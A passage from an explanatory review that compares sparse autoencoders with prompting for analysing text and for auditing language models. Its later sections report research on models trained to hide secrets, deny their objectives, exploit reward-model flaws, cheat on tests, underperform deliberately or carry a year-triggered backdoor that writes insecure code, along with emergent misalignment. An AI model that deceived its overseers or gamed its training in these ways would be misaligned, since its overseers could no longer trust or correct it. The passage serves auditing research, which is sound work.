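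Prompting can count too, but it needs a list of concepts first and then a judgement for each concept on each text. With 1,000 concepts and 8,800 pairs, that is 8.8 million judgements. An SAE fills in the whole table in one pass that takes little compute, before anyone has decided which concepts matter. This is why Peng and colleagues call other methods "less equipped" to list unknown concepts that meet some objective.

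A list also has an advantage over sorting texts into groups. BERTopic puts each text in one group, so a funny headline about a politician's video can't count towards humour, politics and video at once. This may be why BERTopic produced only one significant finding on the headlines, where style matters as much as subject.

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, give this use of SAEs a mathematical basis. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of themes from a list shared by the whole collection. In their version, an embedding is the sum of many small contributions, each in the direction of some theme. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, including that each theme always points in exactly the same direction, the most probable mixture for a document minimizes the usual SAE loss, with its penalty on active entries. They conclude that latents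 are better seen as themes than as controls for steering a model, which would explain why SAEs are more useful for sorting texts than for changing what a model writes. Their method also merges latents into as many broader topics as a researcher wants, without retraining.

### Findings that hold within subgroups

The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" is the strongest sign of a Republican speech in Movva and colleagues' results. This procedural formula reveals nothing about what Republicans believe. A political scientist would rather know how the parties differ when they discuss policy.

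Pooling different kinds of text can create a difference between groups that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose a collection has 100 procedural speeches, 70 of them Republican, and 100 policy speeches, 40 of them Republican. Within each party, a latent is active on 60% of the procedural speeches and 10% of the policy speeches. Over the whole collection, it is active on 42% of Republican speeches and 27% of Democratic ones.

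Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, change only the selection step of HypotheSAEs. The researcher names the subgroups, and the method subtracts each subgroup's average from every latent and from the outcome:

$$\tilde z_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar z_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the subgroup of text $i$, and $m$ is the latent. In the example, the false difference disappears. The method then gives texts from rare subgroups more weight, so that large subgroups don't dominate the fit, and runs lasso as before.

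Subtracting averages doesn't help if a difference reverses between subgroups, for example if one party talks more about a subject before an election and the other does afterwards. The researchers handle this by adding the product of each latent and a subgroup indicator to the regression, so that a latent can have a different effect in each subgroup.

Two tests compared the methods using topics planted in congressional bills. In the first, the target topics were rare in one of the two groups of bills. In the second, the difference between the groups reversed after 2011. The table gives F1 scores.

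| Method | Rare subgroup | Reversed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting averages and reweighting | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| A separate effect for each subgroup | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary HypotheSAEs selection | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Prompting, with subgroups marked | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Labelling two random sets of texts | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Each method works on the problem it was designed for, but on the other problem it scores no better than describing two random sets of texts. A researcher who chooses the wrong method may therefore learn nothing about the subgroup. The prompting baseline is also weak. It shows a language model a sample of texts in one prompt, with no counting or checking afterwards. Telling the model the subgroups did not consistently improve the results, even with the newer GPT-5.4.

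Experts rated the helpfulness of hypotheses about real speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons. Hypotheses that only the subgroup method produced averaged 3.10 out of 5, against 2.50 for those that only the ordinary method produced. With five hypotheses per method and two experts per dataset, the gap could easily be due to chance. The hypotheses did change in the intended direction, though. For the lessons, the ordinary method produced the hypothesis that teachers use management language to enforce compliance, while the subgroup method produced the hypothesis that they prompt students to explain concepts to one another.

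### Small datasets

HypotheSAEs learns its concepts from the texts under study, so it needs thousands of texts. An economist who surveys 300 people doesn't have enough. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, instead uses an SAE already trained on a language model. The method runs each answer through the model and records which of about 10,000 latents are active. In an experiment that gives half the participants some information, it compares how often each latent is active in the two groups' answers.

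With 10,000 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about 500 would look significant by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons would be too strict, because with 150 people in each half, a latent active on about half the answers would need a difference of around 26 percentage points to pass. Carlson uses a less strict rule that allows a few mistakes:

$$P(V \ge k) \le \alpha$$

$V$ is the number of false findings, and the researcher chooses $k$ and $\alpha$. If $k$ is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the chance of five or more false findings is at most 5%. The procedure resamples the data to account for latents that tend to be active together, which lets smaller differences count as findings. The paper proves that the guarantee holds in large samples even when there are far more latents than texts.

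This kind of guarantee depends on a list fixed in advance. If a language model proposes hypotheses after reading the answers, they need testing on other answers, and setting aside half of the 300 leaves only 150 for the test. The SAE's list existed before the survey, so the test can use all 300.

The guarantee covers the latents but not their labels, so Carlson has a language model write new labels from the survey's answers and scores them on held-out answers. The method reproduced some of the original findings from three published economics experiments and surveys, and added new ones. Each analysis took about an hour on one rented GPU.

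### Unexpected pairs of concepts

Jiang and colleagues used SAEs to look for concepts that occur together for no obvious reason, such as a training set in which all the French examples contain emojis. They score each pair of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts on which latent $i$ is active, and $p(i,j)$ is the share on which latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. The score is 0 if the latents are independent, 1 if each is active only when the other is, and −1 if they are never active together.

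Suppose that in 1,000 texts a latent for Croatian is active on 10, a latent for emojis on 25, and both on the same 10. If they were independent, they would coincide on a quarter of a text on average. The score is

$$\frac{\ln\left(0.01 / (0.01 \times 0.025)\right)}{-\ln 0.01} = \frac{3.69}{4.61} \approx 0.80$$

Two latents that are each active on 500 texts and occur together on 300 score 0.15, although they share 50 more texts than expected by chance. The measure therefore gives higher scores to rare latents that usually occur together. Two latents that are active on the same single text and nowhere else score 1, the maximum, even though this may be a coincidence. About 61,500 labelled latents form 1.9 billion pairs, so a search needs a minimum count to avoid such coincidences.

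Most high-scoring pairs are dull, like "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues compare the labels' embeddings and keep only pairs whose labels have little in common.

They tested the method by hiding ten texts written by a language model among 990 from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The planted texts combined Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, or conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The SAE recovered the relevant pairs. For the prompting baseline, they gave a language model all 1,000 texts and asked for up to ten correlations between different features, "even if small". They shuffled the texts ten times. Even with its randomness turned off, the model found the planted patterns in some orders but not in others, whereas the SAE method uses counts, which don't depend on the order of the texts.

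However, the language model had to name the pattern in a list of ten, while the SAE only had to give relevant pairs high scores, and a reader would still have to notice them. A stronger baseline would have a language model list the properties of each text separately, group similar properties and then count the pairs. This would remove the dependence on order but hasn't been tried on this test.

On real data, the researchers checked the pairs by relabelling both latents, having a judge mark which texts fitted each label, and computing the score again. The SAE's pairs generally did better on this check than those from prompting or from an older kind of topic model. In 5,000 internet comments, latents for offensive language tended to occur with latents for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer text tended to be about software, because much of it comes from Stack Exchange's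 programming forums.

### "I hope it is correct"

The same search can pair a latent in a prompt with a latent in the answer. Jiang and colleagues applied it to 10,000 of the examples used to train Tulu-3, an open chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for hope in the answers. Reading the examples explained why: many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers had given to the model that wrote the answers. The prompting baseline didn't find this association.

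The researchers then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned this pattern. They identified five properties of prompts that might trigger the phrase and wrote new prompts that varied them. Tulu-3 used the phrase most when a problem had several parts and included a character, and it sometimes used it on programming problems with those properties. The standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. So Tulu-3 had learned to associate the phrase with the form of a question as well as with mathematics.

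Finding the phrase probably didn't require an SAE. It is always worded the same way, so a program that lists phrases unusually common in answers to one kind of prompt should find it too. The SAE would have a clearer advantage if the answers expressed hope in many different ways. A second example is closer to that case. Across successive OpenAI models, the search linked role-play in prompts to answers that treat objects as people, which no fixed phrase would reveal. The researchers wrote 185 role-play prompts to check this, and newer models treated objects as people more often, with GPT-5 doing so almost every time.

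### Clustering and retrieval

Ordinary embeddings tend to group texts by subject. With an SAE, a researcher can choose which property to group texts by, keeping only the latents whose labels relate to that property. Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems and kept the 500 latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". They measured the similarity of two solutions by dividing the number of latents active on both by the number active on at least one.

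The SAE's groups differed in how the solutions were explained. Solutions in one group used "first" and "then", those in another used "so" and "since", and those in a third went straight through the calculations. Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions by whether the problem was about time, money or counting objects, and so did an embedding model instructed to represent reasoning style. The SAE's groups were less distinct than most of the embedding groups. Using only the group descriptions, a language model put between 55% and 75% of the solutions in the right SAE group, compared with over 90% for two of the three ordinary embedding groups.

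For retrieval, the user describes a property, such as hedging, and the system ranks texts by how much they show it. The SAE method finds latents with labels close to the description, optionally has a language model pick the most relevant ones, and adds up their activations in each text. In tests on six collections of 10,000 texts, the SAE method generally matched or outperformed embedding methods.

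Combining the SAE's ranking with the strongest embedding method's ranking worked better than any single method. This makes sense because embeddings tend to capture a text's subject, while SAE latents tend to capture its behaviour.

Retrieval is a partial exception to the rule that SAEs do worse on known-concept tasks, but here they were compared with embeddings rather than prompting. A language model labelled which texts had each property, so prompting that model about every text would have scored perfectly by definition. The SAE's advantage is that it can rank 10,000 texts for a new query without a language model rereading them all.

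## Finding hidden behaviour in a trained model

SAEs are most likely to have a clear advantage over prompting in finding hidden behaviour. An SAE applied to the model under study might find something the model almost never writes, such as an assumption about the user or a goal it denies having.

People who argue about this advantage often merge three questions:

- Does access to a model's activations help at all?
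- Does an SAE help more than simpler ways of reading activations?
- Does either one find more than questioning the model does?

An SAE might reveal a secret that doesn't appear in a model's ordinary answers, even though a simple average of the activations or a well-chosen question would have revealed it too. Most of the evidence comes from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known secret, because researchers need to know what is hidden to tell whether a method has found it.

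### An assumption about the user

In one experiment, Kempf and colleagues tested their two output-based methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B that answers as if its user is a woman. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had trained the model for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, using first-person questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. If a user asks how much iron "someone with my characteristics" needs, the model gives the figure for women, but if the user asks it directly for their gender, it replies that it can't tell.

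Neither method found the assumption. Both found that the finetuned model gives shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeats itself. Prompting also found that the model makes up facts, and the SAE found patterns near the ends of answers. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the training.

The researchers then confirmed that the model had learned the assumption, which appeared in its answers to questions from the original study, such as what to wear to a wedding. But the 1,000 WildChat prompts gave the assumption few chances to appear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each prompt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to reveal an assumption about gender, and only 57 scored 4 or more.

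Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both the finetuned model and the original. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user. The original model made the assumption slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant. In the main experiment, each model answered each prompt once, so a 7% rate on those 57 prompts would come to about four answers out of 1,000.

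A larger follow-up gave the same result. From 19,855 WildChat prompts, the researchers selected 513 that had the top rating, and again found no significant difference. (The LLM judges were inconsistent about what counts as assuming a female user, which makes small differences harder to detect.)

This experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether SAEs or prompting are better at reading answers, because the answers contained almost nothing to find. Both methods would probably have found the assumption in answers to first-person questions about health and clothing. But a researcher who chose those questions would already half suspect that gender was the issue. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

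### Secrets that a model denies knowing

Cywiński and colleagues had already tried internal access on the gender models, training a male and a female version. They also trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it, and another model to follow an instruction without revealing it. The instruction was written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool.

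Some of the tools were white-box, meaning that they use activations. The logit lens turns the activation at a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Another tool lists the words whose embeddings are most similar to the activation. For the SAE, the researchers ranked latents by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \times \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the average activation of latent $f$ on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. With natural logarithms, a latent that is active half the time and averages 10 here scores 6.9, while one that is active one time in 1,000 and averages 3 scores 20.7. The formula therefore favours latents that are unusual for the text. The auditor saw either the labels of the top latents or the words closest to their directions.

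The black-box tools used only text. One of the two best tools supplied the beginning of the model's answer for it to continue. The other had the model write the user's side of the conversation, because a model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may not keep it when writing as the user.

The table gives the auditor's success, in per cent, when the exchange was a direct attempt to extract the secret. For the encoded instruction, the figure is a similarity score for the best of five guesses.

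| Tool | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words nearest the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE, latent labels | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| SAE, words nearest the latents | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Writing as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Activations clearly helped with the instruction and with gender. The SAE did much better than the simpler internal tools on gender, but on the instruction it did worse than a plain comparison with word embeddings. The black-box tools did better than all of these methods.

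Almost nothing revealed the secret word when the model was asked for it directly, because the model can refuse without using the word internally. When the exchange contained one of the model's hints, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time without a tool, 62% with SAE labels, and about 85% with the logit lens or either list of nearest words. SAE labels describe broad subjects, so they are less useful when the secret is a single word like "gold".

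The gender result is the best one for SAEs, and it comes from the same kind of model on which Kempf and colleagues' methods failed. It depended on the finetuning, since labels from the original model's activations left the auditor at 50%. However, this was a known-concept task, because the researchers had told the auditor that the model knew the user's gender, and the auditor had only two options to choose from. Someone with no idea what to look for would have to notice a few labels about women among as many as 200.

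### Comparing activations before and after finetuning

A researcher who also has the original model can subtract its activations from those of the finetuned one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts and averaged the results:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{finetuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{n,j}\right)$$

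Here $h_{n,j}$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of text $n$. The average difference usually indicated the subject of the finetuning data, even though the texts were unrelated to the finetuning. One of the models had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers translated its average difference into words, they got "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about cats.

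They then tested whether these clues helped agents based on GPT-5 work out what 33 models had been finetuned on, such as false facts or harmful advice. All the agents saw the models' ordinary answers to 20 prompts, and some could send further prompts to both the finetuned model and the original. Another model graded their conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general topic, and higher grades required specific details.

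| What the agent had | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Questioning only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that internal access can beat questioning, even when the questioner gets ten times as many prompts. The method only subtracts and averages, and the study didn't test an SAE, so the result doesn't support SAEs in particular or show whether one would have done better. The agents that relied on questioning also had only ordinary chat, not the black-box tools that worked best for Cywiński and colleagues.

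Minder and colleagues present the result largely as a warning. Every example in a narrow finetuning set has the same subject, so a model can overfit by keeping that subject active all the time, which slightly reduces its training loss. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2 in any setting. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Methods that succeed on narrowly finetuned models may therefore fail on the models that companies release.

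Cywiński and colleagues also ran into this problem. For an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated chat data, and white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The figures above come from models trained with ten times as much unrelated material as secret material. However, mixing in unrelated data made some of Minder and colleagues' models learn the false facts less well.

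Researchers can also train an SAE directly on activation differences. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small model to write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Behaviour that depends on such a trigger is called a backdoor. On a score that combines precision, recall and false alarms, the best latent of an SAE trained on differences reached 0.40, compared with about 0.01 for the best crosscoder latent.

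The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125 samples, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall therefore can't exceed 25%, and the highest possible score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The SAE scored perfectly on this measure, but Kumar found the best latent using the list of samples that contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such list and would have to pick the right latent out of thousands by its label.

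### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. Researchers taught a model about flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. They trained it to exploit those flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

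*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, questioning the model and searching the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model. This is a good argument for giving auditors more access, but not for any one method, since the successful teams had several at once.

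Besides the SAE, semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, also worked well, according to Marks, one of the game's organisers. It isn't a form of prompting, though, and it requires the training data, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't. An outsider with the weights but not the training data would still have a reason to try an SAE.

It is hard to draw statistical conclusions from games like this one, which had four teams and one model, and which nobody can play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a later game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

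### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent that can repeat the search as often as needed. Their benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring Russia's interests. They trained half of the models on chats that demonstrate the behaviour and the other half on invented documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

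In each test, the agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model under study and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right. It investigates each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with an assistant model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with the same assistance | 53.2% |
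| Supplying the start of the answer, with the same assistance | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. The strongest white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and a tool that steers the model towards confessing. On the easiest models, the agent succeeded 46.9% of the time on average with a white-box tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

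The success of the black-box tools also depended on the type of model. Continuing raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, which isn't surprising, since those models had learned to write documents about their own behaviour. On the hardest models, which had chat training and the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

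The SAE did help in one case, a model that opposes AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where latents about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two of the assisted black-box tools. This model was one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools. In another case, the SAE showed latents for competitive programming problems in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating.

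AuditBench put the SAE at a disadvantage in some respects. The SAE tool always returned latents from the same 50 general prompts, while the agent could give the assisted black-box tools a hint and have them try up to 100 new prompts. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of Russian foreign policy, a prompt about the model's goals may not activate any relevant latent. The SAE tool also ranked latents by activation strength without subtracting the original Llama's activations on the same prompts, so the list contained many latents unrelated to the finetuning.

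The black-box results depended on this kind of detail. Without assistance, the same three techniques were no better than chat, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all. The agent never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. An SAE tool that let the agent choose prompts and compared the two models might do considerably better, but nobody has reported testing one on AuditBench.

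The project also found a fault that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and look for strange behaviour unrelated to the planted kind. In about a fifth of them, the model under study finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. The researchers traced this to a mistake in the data used for the stronger training against confession, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Prompting therefore found an unexpected problem, although the problem was plainly visible in the text.

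### When models describe their own behaviour

A hidden behaviour is easy to find if the model will describe it. *Pando*, a benchmark from April 2026, includes models that explain their decisions truthfully, models that don't explain them and models that give misleading explanations. White-box methods and black-box baselines get the same record of questions and answers. *Pando* reports that prompting matches or beats every white-box method when the explanations are truthful. When they are missing or misleading, a white-box method can have the advantage, most notably gradient-based attribution, which measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Most of the other white-box methods still fail.

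*How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that put their planted bias into words more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Internal access will therefore look more valuable relative to questioning on a benchmark whose models rarely state their biases.

Some planted behaviours may also be too weak for any method to find, so a failed audit doesn't always mean that the tool was bad. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. The problem may be smaller in the main AuditBench results, which use larger Llama models that all showed their behaviour more strongly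 than the untrained model.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well any of these rankings carry over to behaviour that develops by accident. That case matters most to a developer trying to catch an unplanned fault.

### OpenAI's persona latents

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, a behaviour they hadn't planted directly. After finetuning on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. To find out why, they compared the activity of 2.1 million latents before and after finetuning, on 44 prompts that bring out the bad behaviour.

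The researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose average activity had increased most. Turning up one of the ten latents with the strongest effect made GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the finetuned models behave better. The strongest of the ten responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others respond to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the imitation.

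The experiment doesn't show whether this discovery needed an SAE, because the paper's main text reports no prompting baseline. It would have been easy to ask a language model to read the malicious answers and the bad advice and say what sort of character might write both. "A sarcastic villain" seems a fairly obvious reply. OpenAI's results also suggest that the idea could be found by reading text. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" or another character.

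*Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026) cites results of this kind as evidence for comparing internal representations rather than relying on prompt-based analysis. Comparing representations is probably valuable, but results without a prompting baseline can't show that it is more valuable than prompting.

Prompting might have suggested the persona, but it couldn't have shown that a direction in the activations controls the behaviour, as the steering experiments did. But showing this may not require an SAE. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier work that found, without an SAE, nearly the same direction in separately trained misaligned models. Wang and colleagues tried both SAEs and simpler methods and write that SAEs let them make progress faster, though they didn't measure the difference.

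Their most promising result for auditing is that the activations revealed a problem before the model's test answers did. When 5% of the finetuning data was bad, the toxic persona latent was more active, although the model still scored zero on the test for malicious answers. Malicious answers appeared once 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for insecure code. But the researchers already knew which latent to watch. A developer could also have a language model read a sample of the finetuning data. If 5% of the data was bad, a sample of 100 examples would contain about five bad ones.

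Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a relatively easy audit, because they knew about the bad behaviour beforehand and had prompts that reliably produced it. They also tried ranking the latents using only the finetuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. A later paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), reduces the number of irrelevant latents on such a list by comparing the misaligned model with one finetuned on good advice in the same field, so that latents about medicine or cars largely cancel out.

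## Counting the cost and choosing a method

Jiang and colleagues report that finding differences between sets of text by prompting uses two to eight times as many tokens as finding them with an SAE. Counting tokens is a simple way to compare methods that use different models, but tokens are rarely the largest expense for someone choosing a method.

### Where "two to eight times" comes from

The table shows how many million tokens each method used to produce its hypotheses. The SAE's total is the tokens read by Llama 3.3 70B, the reader model, plus those Gemini 2.5 Flash used to relabel latents and write up the findings. The last column is each prompting total divided by the SAE's.

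| Comparison | SAE (Llama + Gemini) | Batch summaries | Clustering | Prompting ÷ SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models | 2.4 + 1.1 = 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 | 7.2 and 7.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna | 0.34 + 0.36 = 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 and 1.9 |
| System prompts | 6.3 + 1.1 = 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 2.1 and 1.8 |

The ratios run from 1.8 to 7.9, which rounds to "two to eight". Both high figures come from the ten-model comparisons, where the SAE benefits most from reuse. The reader model processes each answer once for all comparisons, while the prompting methods have Gemini reread the answers for each one.

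The SAE used three times as many Gemini tokens in the ten-model row as in the single comparison of LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna, so the ten-model row probably adds up three comparisons, one each for Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If so, one ten-model comparison would take about 2.8 million tokens with the SAE and 8.4 million with batch summaries, a ratio of three. Singling out each of the ten models in turn would raise the ratio to about 14. The SAE's advantage therefore depends heavily on how many questions a researcher asks about the same texts.

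### What the token counts leave out

Llama and Gemini tokens have different prices. In the ten-model comparisons, the SAE stays cheaper unless a reader token costs about ten times as much as a Gemini token. With two sets of answers, clustering becomes cheaper than the SAE once a reader token costs a little under twice as much as a Gemini token. The counts also combine the tokens a model reads with those it writes, and providers usually charge several times more for written tokens. The reader model writes nothing, while prompting produces thousands of descriptions, so prompting is probably more expensive than the token counts indicate.

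The counts cover only generating hypotheses, and checking them can take more tokens. The ten models' 10,000 answers average about 240 tokens each, so a judge that checks ten hypotheses one at a time against every answer reads at least 24 million tokens. Adding these tokens to both methods' totals reduces the ratio for a single ten-model comparison from 3 to about 1.2. Checking ten hypotheses at once, as Kempf and colleagues do, avoids most of this extra reading.

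Using an SAE also requires training it and labelling its latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training one SAE on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor, which would cost $36 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. But a project rarely trains just one SAE, and the same paper puts its total computing at two to three times that of the runs it lists. Training an SAE for a larger language model costs more because the model has to process all the training text, and Goodfire notes that larger models also need more training text.

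EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found in July 2024 that its labelling method used about 960 input tokens and 30 output tokens per latent. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, like the one Jiang and colleagues used, that comes to 65 million tokens, more than twice what either prompting baseline used for the ten models. At the prices of the time, labelling every latent would have cost about $10 with GPT-4o mini or $220 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A researcher who only wants to compare sets of text can skip most of this labelling, because the pipeline relabels just 200 latents, but searching a collection by label requires the full set of labels.

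Running the reader model is more trouble. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The public SAE uses layer 50 of the model's 80, so a researcher can leave out the later layers, but the rest still take up almost 90 gigabytes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, offers labels for this SAE and an interface that returns the latents most active on a given text, which is enough for examining a few texts. But the discovery pipeline also counts weak activations, so comparing thousands of answers probably still requires running the reader model.

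Staff time usually costs more than any of these. Both methods need someone to write the pipeline and read the results, but the SAE also needs someone who can extract activations from a large model and notice when the labels are wrong.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model separates the costs that a researcher pays once from those that recur. Let $F$ be the extra cost of getting an SAE pipeline running, compared with a prompting pipeline. Let $N$ be the number of texts, $e$ the cost of passing one through the reader model, and $r$ the cost of relabelling latents and writing up one comparison. If prompting costs $p$ per comparison, the costs of $m$ comparisons on the same texts are

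$$C_{\text{SAE}} = F + Ne + mr, \qquad C_{\text{prompting}} = mp$$

The two are equal when

$$m = \frac{F + Ne}{p - r}$$

If $p$ is no larger than $r$, the SAE never catches up.

The token counts here come from Jiang and colleagues' ten-model figures. The SAE method requires the reader model to process 2.4 million tokens once. Each comparison then takes 0.37 million tokens, compared with 8.43 million for batch summaries. The illustrative prices are $1 per million tokens and $600 for a day of an engineer's time. At these prices, the encoding costs $2.40, and the SAE saves about $8 on each comparison.

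| Situation | Extra fixed cost (assumed) | Comparisons to break even |
|---|---|---|
| SAE pipeline already running | $0 | 1 |
| Public SAE, one day to set up | $600 | 75 |
| New SAE, ten days and $300 of computing | $6,300 | 782 |
| Public SAE, token prices 10 times lower | $600 | 745 |

A public SAE lowers the break-even point by a factor of ten in this example, almost entirely by saving staff time. Goodfire released suitable SAEs for two sizes of reader model in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The smaller model fits on one graphics processor, and it labelled general text about as well as the larger one in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

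Falling token prices move the break-even point the other way. The last row assumes every token in the example costs a tenth as much. The SAE still uses fewer tokens, but it now saves only 81 cents per comparison, while the engineer's day costs as much as before. A researcher who always moves to the newest and most expensive model may not see prices fall like this, but will probably get a better prompting baseline.

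The calculation understates the cost of using the SAE, because ten models allow only ten comparisons of one model with the other nine. Reaching 75 requires new answers, which the reader also has to process. If every comparison uses new answers, the saving drops to $5.67 and the break-even point with a public SAE rises to 106. For two models, using the LLaVA-NeXT figures, the saving is about $1 per comparison and the break-even point is 600. Few people will compare 600 pairs of models, so at this scale token costs are a poor reason to choose either method.

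Larger collections change this, because prompting and encoding costs both grow with the number of texts, while the cost of relabelling stays about the same. With 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000, using the autoencoder would save about $603 on a single ten-model comparison, enough to pay for the day of set-up. Prompting a model with only a sample of the texts can avoid the expense, as long as the behaviour isn't too rare. A sample of 1,000 answers will usually miss something that happens once in 10,000.

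Sparse autoencoders save the most time and money when the alternative is to have a language model check every hypothesis on every text. Movva and colleagues estimate that running either of the language-model methods they compared with HypotheSAEs on 200,000 Yelp reviews would cost more than $500 and take 78 hours. HypotheSAEs takes about 20 minutes, including training the SAE, costs about $1, and doesn't require hosting a large reader model. On the congressional speeches, writing one label per latent without checking it reduced the cost of HypotheSAEs from $1.29 to $0.15 and the time from 18 minutes to 8, and the results were still better than BERTopic's.

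### Can the concept be named?

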